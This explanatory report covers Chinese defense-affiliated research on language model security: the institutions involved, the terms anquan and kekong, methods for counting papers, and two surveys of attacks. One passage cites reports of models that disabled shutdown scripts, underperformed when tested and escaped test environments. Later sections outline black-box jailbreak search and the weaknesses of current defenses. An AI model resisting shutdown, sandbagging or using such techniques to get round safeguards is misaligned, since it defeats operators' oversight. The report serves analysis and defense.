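# Chinese Defense-Affiliated Research on Language Model Security

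## The institutions and the vocabulary

Chinese defense-affiliated research on language model security is published work on how to attack language models, test them, and keep them under control. A language model is an AI system, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The researchers work at military universities, a nuclear weapons laboratory, state arms companies, universities with old ties to the arms industry, and bodies linked to the intelligence and police ministries. Most of the attacks they study have English names and an English-language literature, but these institutions are less familiar abroad. Two Chinese words that recur in the field, *anquan* (安全) and *kekong* (可控), have no single English equivalent.

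A "defense-affiliated institution" is a body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party), a weapons laboratory, a state-owned defense firm or a defense-industry university. A "security-linked institution" is one that China's intelligence or police ministries run or have ties to. An author's stated employer is weak evidence about the paper itself. In *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021) sorted a decade of papers by their authors' stated employers, and warned that a paper does not necessarily reflect its institution's official position. They did not check whether authors held second posts elsewhere.

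### Inside the PLA

The Academy of Military Sciences, in Beijing, leads and coordinates military science for the whole PLA, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker*. It works on doctrine, strategy and new technology. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, is the PLA's leading technical university. Both answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces.

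The Army Engineering University is one level down, under the ground force. South China Morning Post's *China announces new military academies as part of PLA modernisation drive* (2025) shows that the ground force still ran it after a reorganization of the military academies in May 2025.

That reorganization changed more at the Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou. For about ten years the university trained people for the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare together. In 2024 Beijing dissolved that force and split it in three. According to *The PLA Goes Back to School* (Weiss and Green, 2025), the Zhengzhou campus gave up foreign languages to NUDT and battlefield information assurance to a new university in Wuhan, but kept cryptography, network security and the mathematics behind them. Most of its cyber students should now go on to the Cyberspace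 Force, whose tasks include network attack, network defense and the use of new technologies such as AI.

Because of these moves, the affiliation on a paper may be out of date. The new Wuhan university absorbed a college of NUDT and a communications school of the Army Engineering University, so a paper from 2023 can list a unit under its former institution. Older papers from Zhengzhou may name a force that no longer exists. Weiss and Green worked largely from maps, satellite images and social-media video of the campuses, which show more about the buildings than the people, and they say that faculty assignments and new curricula remain unclear.

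The broadest survey of what PLA researchers publish, by Murdick and colleagues, covers 2010 to 2019. It found that most of the AI papers appeared only in Chinese, and that computer vision was a far more common topic than language. Subjects matched each force's mission: Navy authors wrote about radar signals and underwater vehicles, Rocket Force authors about missile guidance, and NUDT authors about robots that can cross rough ground. The smaller body of language research dealt with sentiment analysis, social media and text classification. Because the survey predates ChatGPT, we can't learn from it what the PLA thinks about jailbreaks. One finding is still relevant, which is that English-language papers widened the range of topics more in language research than in any other area, relative to what the same forces published in Chinese.

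### The nuclear weapons academy and the arms companies

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) is the only organization in China that designs, develops and produces nuclear weapons. This description comes from *Twenty Years of the NSAF Joint Fund*, a Chinese article on the academy's research fund translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CAEP was founded in 1958. It also works on lasers, directed-energy weapons and conventional arms, according to Joske's *China Defence Universities Tracker* (2019), the report that launched the ASPI database. CAEP is a state weapons laboratory rather than a PLA school, and ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) lists the nuclear weapons program separately from 50 PLA institutions.

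Although CAEP's mission is secret, its researchers published more than 1,500 papers with foreign co-authors between 2000 and 2019, by Joske's count. The academy is remote and has trouble recruiting people for basic research, so since 2001 it and the National Natural Science Foundation of China have run a joint fund that pays scientists at other institutions to do some. CSET presumes that this work benefits CAEP. A paper that acknowledges the fund had CAEP's sponsorship, but its author may never have worked for the academy.

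Twelve state-owned defense conglomerates build the PLA's aircraft, missiles, ships, guns and electronics. An agency of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the defense industry. The firms to know are China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the ground weapons maker NORINCO, China State Shipbuilding Corporation, and the aircraft maker AVIC. Each is a holding company with its own research institutes, which often go by numbers, such as CETC's 54th.

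Many of these institutes keep a low public profile, and contract notices can reveal more about their work than journals do. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. CETC won 90 of them, the most of any state firm. Institutes and laboratories under the state firms won 121, worth about $133 million, for products such as drone-control simulators and software that merges data from several sources. The dataset includes only unclassified notices, which are an unknown share of the total.

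### The Seven Sons of National Defense

The universities nicknamed the Seven Sons of National Defense (国防七子) are in four cities. Beijing has Beihang University and Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin has Harbin Engineering University and Harbin Institute of Technology, Xi'an has Northwestern Polytechnical University, and Nanjing has both Nanjing University of Science and Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The seven are nominally civilian because the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs them, but Joske thinks "defence universities" would be more accurate. About half of their research spending goes to defense, and roughly 60% does at Beihang. All seven hold clearances for top-secret weapons work. Just under 30% of their graduates who find jobs go into the defense sector, as do up to half of those with doctorates.

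By the same figures, roughly half of the research money and seven in ten of the employed graduates go somewhere other than defense. These are large universities that publish across engineering and computer science, so the university's name alone does not show whether a Beihang paper on jailbreaks came out of a military project or an ordinary computer science group. Funding statements, co-authors and the home laboratory are better clues, though Joske found that many defense laboratories leave the word "defence" out of their official English names.

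Many universities outside the Seven Sons also have defense ties. The defense-industry agency has signed agreements to build up defense research at 61 other universities, including Tsinghua and Peking. More than 150 universities hold some level of clearance for classified weapons projects. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, is not one of the Seven Sons but spent about 30% of its research budget on defense in 2015. McFaul and colleagues found PLA contracts going to universities with no well-documented defense links. A definition of "defense-affiliated" that covered all these cases would include much of Chinese computer science and be too broad to be useful.

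ASPI grades institutions from low to very high risk to help foreign universities and governments vet partners. The grades measure how close an institution is to the military and security services. A university's "very high" grade does not show whether a given paper has a military purpose.

### The intelligence and police ministries

The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service. Joske identifies two universities that it runs, Jiangnan Social University in Suzhou and the University of International Relations in Beijing, though there may be more. Both train intelligence officers and do research for the ministry. Very little of that research is public under the ministry's own name. Murdick and colleagues found fewer than 50 papers and dropped the ministry from their study.

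The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, is more open. Its researchers publish on recognizing people by face, fingerprint and gait, and on detecting forged images. It also shares laboratories with several universities. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that keeps domestic order, has a specialty in steganography, hiding messages inside images.

Police affiliates have also worked on language model security. A 2025 report on AI risk from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had four authors, whose affiliations included the Ministry of Public Security. The report cites a study of jailbreaks from the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany and a widely used Western list of the ten worst vulnerabilities in language model applications, according to *AI Safety/Security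 Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter, ChinAI.

CAICT is part of a separate, civilian AI safety community with its own testing and standards bodies. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identifies CAICT, the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the standards committee TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) as the most promising partners for foreign safety institutes on technical work and standards. TC260 matters for the vocabulary because its national framework for AI risk defines many of the terms in Chinese and provides an official English version.

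### How a model learns to refuse, and how attacks get around it

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it fluency and much knowledge, some of it dangerous. Then they train it on a much smaller set of sample answers, including refusals. Usually, people or a second model then compare answers, and developers train the model to give more of the preferred kind. Alignment means training or designing a model to act as its developers or users intend.

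A refusal is therefore a learned tendency. The knowledge from the first stage is still in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and an input unlike anything in the later training may lead the model to reveal it. Developers often add separate filters, or guardrails, that screen questions and answers, and attackers look for gaps in those too.

Suppose a cinema chain trains a chatbot to talk about films without giving away their endings. A jailbreak is a wording a customer finds that gets the chatbot to reveal an ending. In a prompt injection, the customer may have done nothing wrong. Someone else has planted an instruction on a page of film reviews, and the chatbot reads the page while answering a question about showtimes and follows the instruction. In data poisoning, somebody corrupts the material the chatbot learns from or looks things up in, such as the reviews, so that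 it gives false endings. A backdoor is a hidden trigger. The chatbot passes every test until a particular odd phrase appears, and then it gives away endings. An attacker can plant a backdoor through poisoned data or by altering the model's weights directly.

A sensible developer hires people to attack its model before release, which is called red teaming. They will probably report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as having broken the safeguards. This rate depends heavily on the judge. Robustness is a broader term for how well the model keeps behaving correctly when given strange or hostile inputs.

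Chinese official usage groups attacks on language models differently from English-language research. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has one entry, "injection attacks", for both hostile inputs that lead a model past its guardrails and malicious instructions inserted into the input. English-language researchers usually treat these as separate problems, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The entry also includes tampering with weights and planting backdoors. Data poisoning is broader in Chinese official usage than in much English usage, since it extends to the documents, web pages and agent memory that a model consults after its release. Two surveys can therefore describe the same attack under different names.

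The framework also has an entry on unreliable safeguards. It says that a model fails to learn the safety rules when its alignment training is insufficient. Only the vendor designs a closed model's safeguards, and outsiders have trouble auditing them. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the developer cannot repair every copy. These entries all belong to a class called "inherent safety risks" in the official English version. The Chinese term is 内生安全, often translated as "endogenous security". Some Chinese researchers use the term instead for a defense built into a system's architecture.

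One difference is what the safeguards are meant to prevent. TC260 lists the production of illegal information as the harm from injection attacks, and Chinese content rules cover political content. A TC260 standard for testing generative AI checks for bias, privacy violations and, according to IAPS, political control over what the model generates. The same jailbreak technique may work in both China and the United States but extract an answer that is forbidden only in China.

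### Anquan: safety or security

English-speaking AI researchers tend to use "safety" for preventing harm that a system causes by malfunction or misbehavior, and "security" for protection against an adversary. The distinction is blurry, but people and institutes specialize in one or the other. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both.

The word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", and English translations of the TC260 framework's title, 人工智能安全治理框架, differ on which to use. The committee's own English title is "AI Safety Governance Framework". When the first version came out in September 2024, the Chinese government's English-language website carried Xinhua's report on it, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The official translation itself uses both words. *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* has "safety" on the cover, but its first principle includes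 the phrase "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", which is standard language from Chinese diplomacy.

Specialist translators have not settled on whether to use "safety" or "security". DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, rendered a phrase of Xi Jinping's in 2018 as "secure, reliable, and controllable". In an editor's note to its forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, DigiChina also accepts "safe" and acknowledges that the right English word varies by context and is rarely perfect. ChinAI writes "Safety/Security".

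Context sometimes settles whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". The Chinese name of CAEP's research fund contains 国家安全, which can only mean "national security", yet the article about the fund gives its English name as "National Safety Academic Fund". CSET corrected this mistranslation in its own version and speculated that the authors had probably wanted the fund to sound benign to foreigners.

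When a paper has *anquan* in its title, the English title is therefore poor evidence of what worried the authors. The framework's own list of *anquan* risks includes models that make things up, jailbreaks, and models that deceive their testers. To tell whether a paper concerns accidents or attacks, a reader has to look at who acts in the threat it describes, on what, and with what result.

### Three meanings of "controllable"

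*Kekong* (可控) is harder to pin down, because translators nearly always render it as "controllable" and the English word hides the differences.

In its engineering sense, "controllability" (可控性) means that the operator can stop the system. In a boxed passage, TC260 cites industry reports of models that kept working after a shutdown order by changing or disabling the shutdown script, models that lowered their performance when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 says such behavior challenges a model's operational controllability (操作可控性) and the ability to interrupt it. English-speaking safety researchers would call this loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

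"Controllable" also has a political sense, that the state can govern the technology and its output. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks. He called for faster lawmaking and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", in the translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). A model could meet this standard but fail the engineer's, or the reverse. For example, a model that shuts down on command but discusses banned subjects is controllable to its operator but a problem for the censor. Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) covers a November 2025 session on control over online speech. According to the introductory note to the English translation, Xi seemed to regard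 AI as more of a help to that control than a threat.

The third sense concerns suppliers. In the same April speech, Xi called for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) base of AI chips and software, which DigiChina explains as free of problematic dependence on foreigners or interference by them. A model that runs entirely on Chinese chips would count as controllable in this sense even if nobody could switch it off. According to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017), Chinese banking rules of 2014 had already turned "secure and controllable" into specific procurement requirements for certain hardware and software, including Chinese-owned intellectual property, a controllable supply chain and government-certified encryption. The *anquan* risks in the 2026 framework include certain countries using export controls to cut off chips, software and services.

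The neighboring words usually show which sense a writer means. *Zizhu* (自主, "autonomous" or "independent") before *kekong* points to the supply chain. References to interruption or human intervention point to the operator, and references to supervision and law point to the state. But the preface to the 2026 framework also sets out a guiding principle of ensuring that AI is *anquan kekong* (安全可控), and the phrase could have any of the three senses there because no neighboring words narrow it.

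## How much research is public, and how to count it

Nobody appears to have published a count of language model security papers by Chinese defense-affiliated authors. The closest is a survey by Murdick and colleagues of all AI research by China's security forces. Its data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Counts of Chinese AI safety papers are more recent, but they don't separate out defense institutions.

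### A baseline from before ChatGPT

In October 2020, Murdick and colleagues searched CNKI, the largest Chinese database of academic journals, and three worldwide databases. They used Chinese keywords and a machine-learning classifier to find the AI papers, and did not assess the papers' quality. They credited a paper to an organization if at least one author listed that organization as an employer.

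Security-force authors published about 716,000 papers on all subjects between 2010 and 2019, 83% of them in Chinese venues. Of their AI papers, 51,602 (93%) were available only in the Chinese database CNKI, and the other 3,734 were published elsewhere, mostly in English. From 2017 to 2019, the forces' total output fell by about 3% a year, while their AI output grew by 18% a year.

The researchers then grouped papers that cite one another into clusters, each a rough proxy for a research topic. They labeled the clusters with the most AI content as vision, language, robotics or general AI.

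| Force | AI papers in CNKI | Papers in language clusters |
|---|---|---|
| People's Liberation Army | 45,940 | 330 |
| Ministry of Public Security | 2,452 | 47 |
| People's Armed Police | 1,459 | 6 |

The middle column adds up to more than the 49,105 separate papers because a paper with authors from two forces counts once for each. The language column totals only 383 papers in ten years, about 3% of the 13,093 papers in labeled clusters. Most of the PLA's share, 283 papers, came from a mixed category that covers the ground force, the Academy of Military Sciences, NUDT and the former Strategic Support Force.

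These figures are a useful baseline for the volume and language of publications, but a poor one for their topics. Murdick and colleagues put intrusion detection and computer network operations under general AI. A modern jailbreak paper could plausibly go in that category or the language category, depending on which papers it cites, so anyone repeating the study would first have to decide how to classify such papers.

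The count also depends on the choice of database. The Chinese-language papers covered 97 language clusters, and the English-language papers added another 89. Searching only CNKI would therefore have missed almost half of the clusters, and searching only English venues would have missed most of the papers.

"Military AI paper" is also a broader label than it sounds, since about 12% of the AI papers had an author at a hospital or another medical organization. But the study covers only the PLA and the two police forces. It excludes work from the nuclear weapons academy, the state arms companies and the Seven Sons, except papers their researchers wrote with someone from one of those forces.

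### Newer counts

Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, publishes the most regular count of Chinese safety research. It released the 2026 edition of its "State of AI Safety in China" report on July 14, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In the report, Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety (the safety of the most capable models) in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

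None of those figures shows how many authors work for the PLA, a weapons laboratory or a defense-industry university. Authors counted as "at universities" could be at Tsinghua or at Beihang, which is a defense-industry university.

Concordia AI's earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted preprints and published papers about frontier models that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It excluded work on autonomous weapons, to keep the focus on non-military risks, and on security topics such as the theft of model weights, but it included work on robustness to attack. Under those rules, a jailbreak paper from a PLA university would be on topic, while a paper about protecting a military model from theft would not.

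Concordia AI identified key groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, since those people probably guided the work. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among those names on at least three papers. This is a sensible way to find leading safety labs, but it would miss a weapons institute that supplied only middle authors, even if it did so on a dozen papers.

The 2024 edition reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. The count for April 2026 was 57, which suggests rapid growth, but that is a single month compared with an average, and the selection rules may have changed. We can't tell from these figures whether defense-affiliated work has grown faster or slower than the rest.

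### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

Research can be counted from papers, which researchers chose and had permission to publish, or from contracts, which show what the military paid for. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 contract award notices for 2023 and 2024, naming 1,560 winning organizations, and looked closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts.

State-owned companies received the most money, with contracts worth $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for firms that report no state ownership and $43.4 million for universities and research institutes. State-owned companies' contracts averaged about $747,000, more than four times the size of the others. The total for universities and research institutes is probably too low, because 36% of their contracts listed no price, compared with about a fifth of the companies' contracts.

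Firms that report no state ownership won the most contracts, 764, and made up 243 of the 338 repeat winners. Two-thirds of them started after 2010. iFlytek Digital, a company with close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, led with 20 contracts, including one for a system to process and translate speech. A survey of papers by PLA authors could easily miss a supplier like this, even though its products are closer to language models than most of what the PLA publishes.

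Research institutions won 423 contracts. The Seven Sons won 114 of these, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, won 92. Northwestern Polytechnical University won the most of the Seven Sons, with 33. In older publication data, Murdick and colleagues found 106 papers by Air Force authors in the Air Force's most active AI cluster. Of these, 56 were written with one of the Seven Sons, almost always Northwestern Polytechnical.

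A contract is firmer evidence of work for the military than a co-author's address, but it identifies an institution and rarely a researcher. Contracts are also of little use for measuring research on language model security. McFaul and colleagues counted any notice that supported AI-enabled or autonomous technology, including drones, logistics systems, virtual reality and language models, and had no separate category for attacks on models or defenses against those attacks. They were also missing some notices from the first four months of 2023, so trends over the two years are uncertain.

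A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines demand rather than supply, using thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from the same two years. A request shows what a military unit wants, even if no supplier can build it yet.

### Counting three papers

Suppose somebody did set out to count defense-affiliated papers on language model security. The total would depend heavily on how they treated co-authors.

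Whole counting, the method Murdick and colleagues used, credits a full paper to an institution if any author works there. Fractional counting divides each paper equally among its authors, and splits an author's share if they list two employers. Three papers show how much the results can differ.

*A review of black-box jailbreak attacks on large language models for optimization* (Tao (陶), Huang (黄) and colleagues, 2026) sorts automated jailbreak methods into families. Five of its seven authors list the PLA's Army Engineering University in Nanjing, and the other two are at Sichuan University. One of the five also lists a vocational college in Nantong, so that author's share is split evenly between the two institutions, and the PLA's share of the paper is 4.5/7, or about 64%.

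The second paper, *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is a broad review of attacks and privacy risks published in a Chinese computing journal. One of its nine authors works at the Institute of Computer Application of CAEP, the nuclear weapons academy. The third is a competition paper with six authors, one from NUDT.

| Paper | Authors | Defense-affiliated share | Whole count | Fractional count |
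|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak survey | 7 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Risk survey | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Competition paper | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Total | 22 | 6.5 | 3 | 0.92 |

The same three papers therefore count as three under whole counting and slightly less than one under fractional counting. Whole counting measures how many papers a defense-affiliated researcher had some part in, which a university checking its partners might want to know. Fractional counting is better for comparing institutions because it divides the credit for a shared paper instead of giving each institution full credit.

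That duplication is common in AI research. About 60% of AI papers have authors from more than one institution, according to an industry index reported in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). If each institution claims every paper with its name on it, the combined total will be far higher than the number of papers.

Small decisions also change the fractional total. Leaving out the Nantong job raises it from 0.92 to 0.99. The risk survey is harder to classify. Its first author is affiliated with both Zhejiang University and a college of Guizhou University called 人民武装学院, roughly "People's Armed College". Local Chinese offices that handle conscription and the militia also have "People's Armed" in their names. If the college counts as defense-affiliated, the total becomes 0.98. The name alone is weak evidence for that, and it doesn't show what the author does there.

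Fractional counting also assumes that every author did the same amount of work, which is rarely true. The order of names helps a little in judging who led a paper. On the jailbreak survey, the first author and the last three all list the Army Engineering University, so it looks like a PLA-led paper. On the risk survey, the CAEP researcher is fourth of nine, while the first, last and corresponding authors all list Zhejiang University. By Concordia AI's test of who guided the work, the jailbreak survey would count toward a PLA group, but the risk survey would not count toward CAEP. A good count would report the number of papers with any defense-affiliated author, the fractional total, and the number of papers that a defense-affiliated researcher led.

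### What a count would miss

Classified research is the largest gap, and outsiders can't measure it and have only indirect clues. The Ministry of State Security, for example, had only 21 papers in CNKI between January 2005 and June 2020. Murdick and colleagues suspected that the People's Armed Police kept a larger fraction of its research secret than the national police did, and that researchers avoided discussing specific uses of AI in public.

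This gap probably skews the mix of topics as well as the total. A test of a model that the PLA relies on would reveal weaknesses in a working system, so it is much less likely to appear in a journal than a survey of other people's published attacks, which reveals little. A public count will therefore tend to overstate how academic and general the work is, and a topic's absence from the journals isn't evidence that the PLA is ignoring it.

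Authors also decide which employers to list. Someone with posts at a military institute and a civilian university can publish under the civilian one, and a search by affiliation won't find the military post. Translation can hide even a listed affiliation. The English version of the risk survey gives the Guizhou college as "College of Renwu", a transliteration of a Chinese abbreviation. A search for "military" or "armed" in English addresses would miss it, though a search in Chinese would find it.

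Name changes can also distort the count. A search that reused the force names from the 2021 study would show the output of the dissolved Strategic Support Force falling to nothing after 2024, even if the same people were still writing the same kind of papers. Institutions can also change names while a paper awaits publication. The journal received the risk survey in April 2024 and published it in the eighth issue of 2025, and the PLA reorganized its academies in between. Anyone counting papers from those years needs a dated list of old and new names.

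Whole counting, hospital papers and loose definitions of "defense-affiliated" inflate the count, while secrecy, unlisted posts and missed names reduce it. There is no reason to think these errors cancel out.

### What one co-author can show

A single defense-affiliated author on a paper means that somebody at that institution worked on the subject, or at least put their name to it, and had contact with the other authors. Their employer probably didn't object to the publication. The CAEP affiliation on the risk survey is reasonable evidence that at least one person at a nuclear weapons academy follows the literature on attacks against language models.

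An author's affiliation with the academy is not evidence that the academy ordered the survey, paid for it or agrees with it. The other eight authors may have no connection to weapons work, and could know the academy's author simply as a former classmate or through a shared grant. The same caution applies to American researchers who co-author papers with researchers at PLA institutes.

If an institute repeatedly appears in leading author positions on papers about one kind of attack, it probably has a research group on the subject. A contract or grant from a military sponsor would be stronger evidence of a military purpose. The jailbreak survey acknowledges a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The risk survey acknowledges two grants from the same foundation and one from a national research and development program. Neither survey names the PLA or CAEP as a sponsor,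 so the funding statements don't show a military purpose, even for the survey with five PLA authors.

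## Surveys of attacks from a PLA university and a nuclear weapons laboratory

A survey paper sorts and assesses other people's published work, usually without adding new attacks. An 18-page survey by Tao and colleagues, a team mostly from the PLA's Army Engineering University, covers a single branch of jailbreak research. A 40-page survey by Jiang and colleagues covers nearly all the security and privacy risks of language models. One of its nine authors is at the nuclear weapons academy CAEP.

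### Searching for a jailbreak from outside the model

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, its architecture and often its training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, like the customer of the cinema chatbot or anyone who uses a commercial model through a website. Jiang and colleagues consider black-box attacks the more realistic danger because companies mostly run their models in the cloud and keep the weights private.

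Optimization means searching for the input that scores highest on some measure. Let *q* be a question the model should refuse, *p* a prompt the attacker builds around it, and *M(p)* the model's reply. A judge *E* scores how fully the reply answers the question, and the attacker looks for the *p* that maximizes *E(q, M(p))*. A white-box attacker can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would shift the model's output. A black-box attacker has no gradient and has to learn from the replies, one query at a time.

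Tao and colleagues chose automated search because, they say, it succeeds more often and gets past common detectors. They say that handwritten jailbreaks and templates tend to have low success rates, generalize poorly, and go out of date quickly as developers improve their safeguards, while white-box attacks need gradients and often fail on other models.

They sort the black-box methods into four families. Genetic algorithm methods keep the prompts that come closest to working and recombine them. Reinforcement learning methods train a program to choose changes to a prompt by rewarding it for progress. Fuzzing comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program large numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. In what they call "LLM-based adversarial optimization", a second language model writes the prompts and revises them based on the replies.

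All four repeat a loop of trying, scoring and adjusting, and they differ mainly in what does the adjusting. The loop usually takes many queries, which gives defenders a chance to stop it. Jiang and colleagues point out that providers often limit how many queries a user can make, so a search may use up its queries before it finds anything.

### Human feedback and the weaknesses of defenses

Tao and colleagues take successful jailbreaks as evidence of the limits of alignment techniques like reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which people compare a model's answers.

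This criticism is fair, but RLHF does help. Jiang and colleagues describe an evaluation that gave a model each prompt 25 times and recorded whether any reply was toxic. With ordinary prompts, the rate was about 1% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with RLHF, and about 30% for the older GPT-3, which was not. So the training works fairly well with users who aren't trying to break it, but Jiang and colleagues think a cleverly designed prompt can generally get around it.

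The surveys cite *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) to explain why attacks work. It describes two ways that safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, which arise because developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization, in which the model can handle kinds of input that its safety training never covered. More human feedback of the same kind would not obviously fix either problem.

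Attackers can also exploit the feedback. Rando and Tramèr, whose work is in the same survey, showed that a dishonest rater could use it to plant a backdoor that worked on prompts the model had never seen in training.

Tao and colleagues find existing defenses weak in real-time performance, generalizability and "attack-defense balance". The defenses listed in Jiang and colleagues' survey include examples of each problem.

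A filter's real-time performance depends on how long it makes the user wait for an answer. ONION, a defense against backdoors, looks for hidden trigger words by deleting each word of an input in turn and using a small language model to measure how much more natural the remaining text becomes. So a 300-word input needs about 300 extra measurements. Jailbreak filters face the same tradeoff between thoroughness and speed.

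A defense generalizes if it works on attacks that its designers hadn't seen. Early automated jailbreaks often contained gibberish, which a filter could catch by checking how natural the text was. Later methods searched for readable prompts, which got past that check.

The phrase "attack-defense balance" is vaguer. It probably refers to the imbalance between an attacker, who needs only one gap, and a defender, who has to close all of them. Tao and colleagues also want to balance a model's security with its performance, which is a separate problem. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that won't respond to any prompt containing the word "massacre", which would make it a poor source on history.

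Tao and colleagues call for dynamic defense architectures, which would adapt as attacks change, and for standardized benchmarks, so that researchers test against the same thing.

These aims conflict slightly. Do-Not-Answer, a fixed test set that Jiang and colleagues describe, covers 61 specific risks. It is cheap and what it measures is clear, but it goes out of date. JADE, a testing platform, stays current by rewriting its questions in more complicated language until the model's safeguards fail. However, it costs more, and its scores are hard to compare from year to year. One compromise would be to keep the scoring rules the same and update the questions.

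### Thirteen threats, and two mentions of war

Jiang and colleagues divide the risks to language models into 13 threats.

| Group | Threats |
|---|---|
| Conventional security | Adversarial examples (small changes to an input that cause errors), backdoors, data poisoning |
| New security | Unsafe content, malicious use, model hijacking (making a model do a hidden second job at its owner's expense), resource exhaustion (inputs that make it slow and costly to run) |
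| Privacy | Membership inference (finding out whether someone's data was in the training set), training-data extraction, model inversion (reconstructing private text from a model's outputs), jailbreaks that release private data, model extraction (copying a model through its answers), prompt theft (copying the hidden instructions a company gives its model) |

The "unsafe content" entry covers false statements, abuse, bias and anything illegal. The overall list is similar to those in English-language surveys, and most of the studies it draws on are in English.

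The survey uses the English words "security" and "safety" in its Chinese text to separate two kinds of *anquan*. "Security" covers conventional threats, which damage the model's integrity or availability, and "safety" covers new ones, which harm the people who use or run the model, or the environment. Resource exhaustion counts as a safety problem because it wastes energy. This differs from the usual English distinction, and many English-speaking researchers would call resource exhaustion a security problem because an attacker causes it on purpose.

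Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection but regard them as largely the same, a treatment similar to the TC260 framework's. The survey also uses "black-box" in two senses. In the chapter on adversarial examples, it means that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. In the chapter on backdoors, it means that the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its eventual task.

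The survey does not discuss the use of language models in weapons, command or military intelligence. It mentions war in two passages on unsafe content, both times in connection with propaganda. The first describes text as a tool of "information war" and "public-opinion war", which can manipulate people's political positions and even affect a country's form of government. The second covers output that breaks the law, such as text that attacks the ruling party's legitimacy or distorts history to turn people against the state. According to the survey, governments pay close attention to such content because of these new forms of war. It then cites China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that would subvert state power.

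Nothing connects the nuclear weapons academy (CAEP) specifically to the survey's remarks about war. According to the survey's contribution statement, the first author, who lists Zhejiang University and the Guizhou college as affiliations, reviewed the literature and wrote the paper. Another Zhejiang researcher was responsible for most of the chapter on defenses. The CAEP researcher was one of three people who refined and proofread the text. The journal's author notes list that researcher's interests as "equipment information security" and AI security, so the subject was familiar.

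The Western literature in the survey also has a military link. A 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues describe as the first on adversarial examples in text, appeared at an IEEE conference on military communications.

The survey ends by predicting that attackers will combine text with images and sound, borrow tricks from social engineering, and use groups of AI agents to mislead a model gradually over many turns. To counter the agents, it suggests monitoring inputs and outputs in real time, which is close to the dynamic defense that Tao and colleagues want.

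### Why attack success rates from different papers can't be compared

The competition paper had six authors, one of them from the National University of Defense Technology. IJCAI (2025) workshop organizers also ran a public challenge on the security of large generative models at the same conference.

It is hard to rank attacks or defenses by the attack success rates their inventors publish because research papers, unlike contests, usually don't share the same test and scoring. Researchers can choose the questions, the target model, the judge, the definition of success and how many tries count as one attempt.

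Studies define a successful jailbreak in different ways. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, compared seven studies and found seven different combinations of definition and method. In one study, any reply that contained no refusal phrase counted as a success. In others, the test was whether the reply answered the question directly, whether it was harmful, or whether it broke OpenAI's or Meta's policies. Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, count a jailbreak as successful only if the model understood the request and answered it completely.

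Some of the most striking figures in the surveys depend on how a study counted successful attacks. Jiang and colleagues report that certain jailbreaks worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 99% of the time. That figure comes from a study by Shen and colleagues, who had a language model decide whether each reply directly answered the question. It can't be compared with a rate from Zou and colleagues, who checked replies for refusal phrases.

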